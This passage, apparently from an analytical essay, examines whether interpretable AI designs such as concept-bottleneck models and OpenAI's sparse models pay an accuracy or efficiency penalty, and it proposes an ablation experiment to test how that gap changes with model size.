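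Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. They prove that a fully expressive model can contain an interpretable one that its side channel never disturbs. This property is useful, but it doesn't make the side channel readable. When they switched off the side channel in their model, perplexity returned to about the level of the pure bottleneck, so the full model's accuracy depends heavily on the part that isn't interpretable. Their theory predicts such a loss of accuracy, because concepts computed from the input can't contain more information about the answer than the input does.

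In their April survey, Gao and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability and performance "need not be mutually exclusive". They cite OpenAI's sparse models as one example of a design that remains competitive at scale, but the models' developers report the opposite. Later they are more cautious, noting that these models are hard to scale, that most interpretable designs have been tried only at small or moderate sizes, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability. Sparsity and modularity are easy to measure, but a sparse feature can still have several unrelated meanings.

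Interpretability can improve with scale even if it always carries a penalty in performance or efficiency. OpenAI's sparse models become more interpretable and more capable as they grow, but they are still at least 100 times less efficient than dense ones. Guide Labs' results likewise concern how the penalty changes with model size, and a penalty can stay constant without disappearing.

The most informative experiment for concept models would be to train models of several sizes, switch off everything except the named concepts, and measure how much worse the predictions become. If that gap shrank as the models grew, the readable part would be improving along with the rest. If it stayed the same or widened, more of the larger models' ability would come from the unnamed parts, even if all four of Guide Labs' measures improved.
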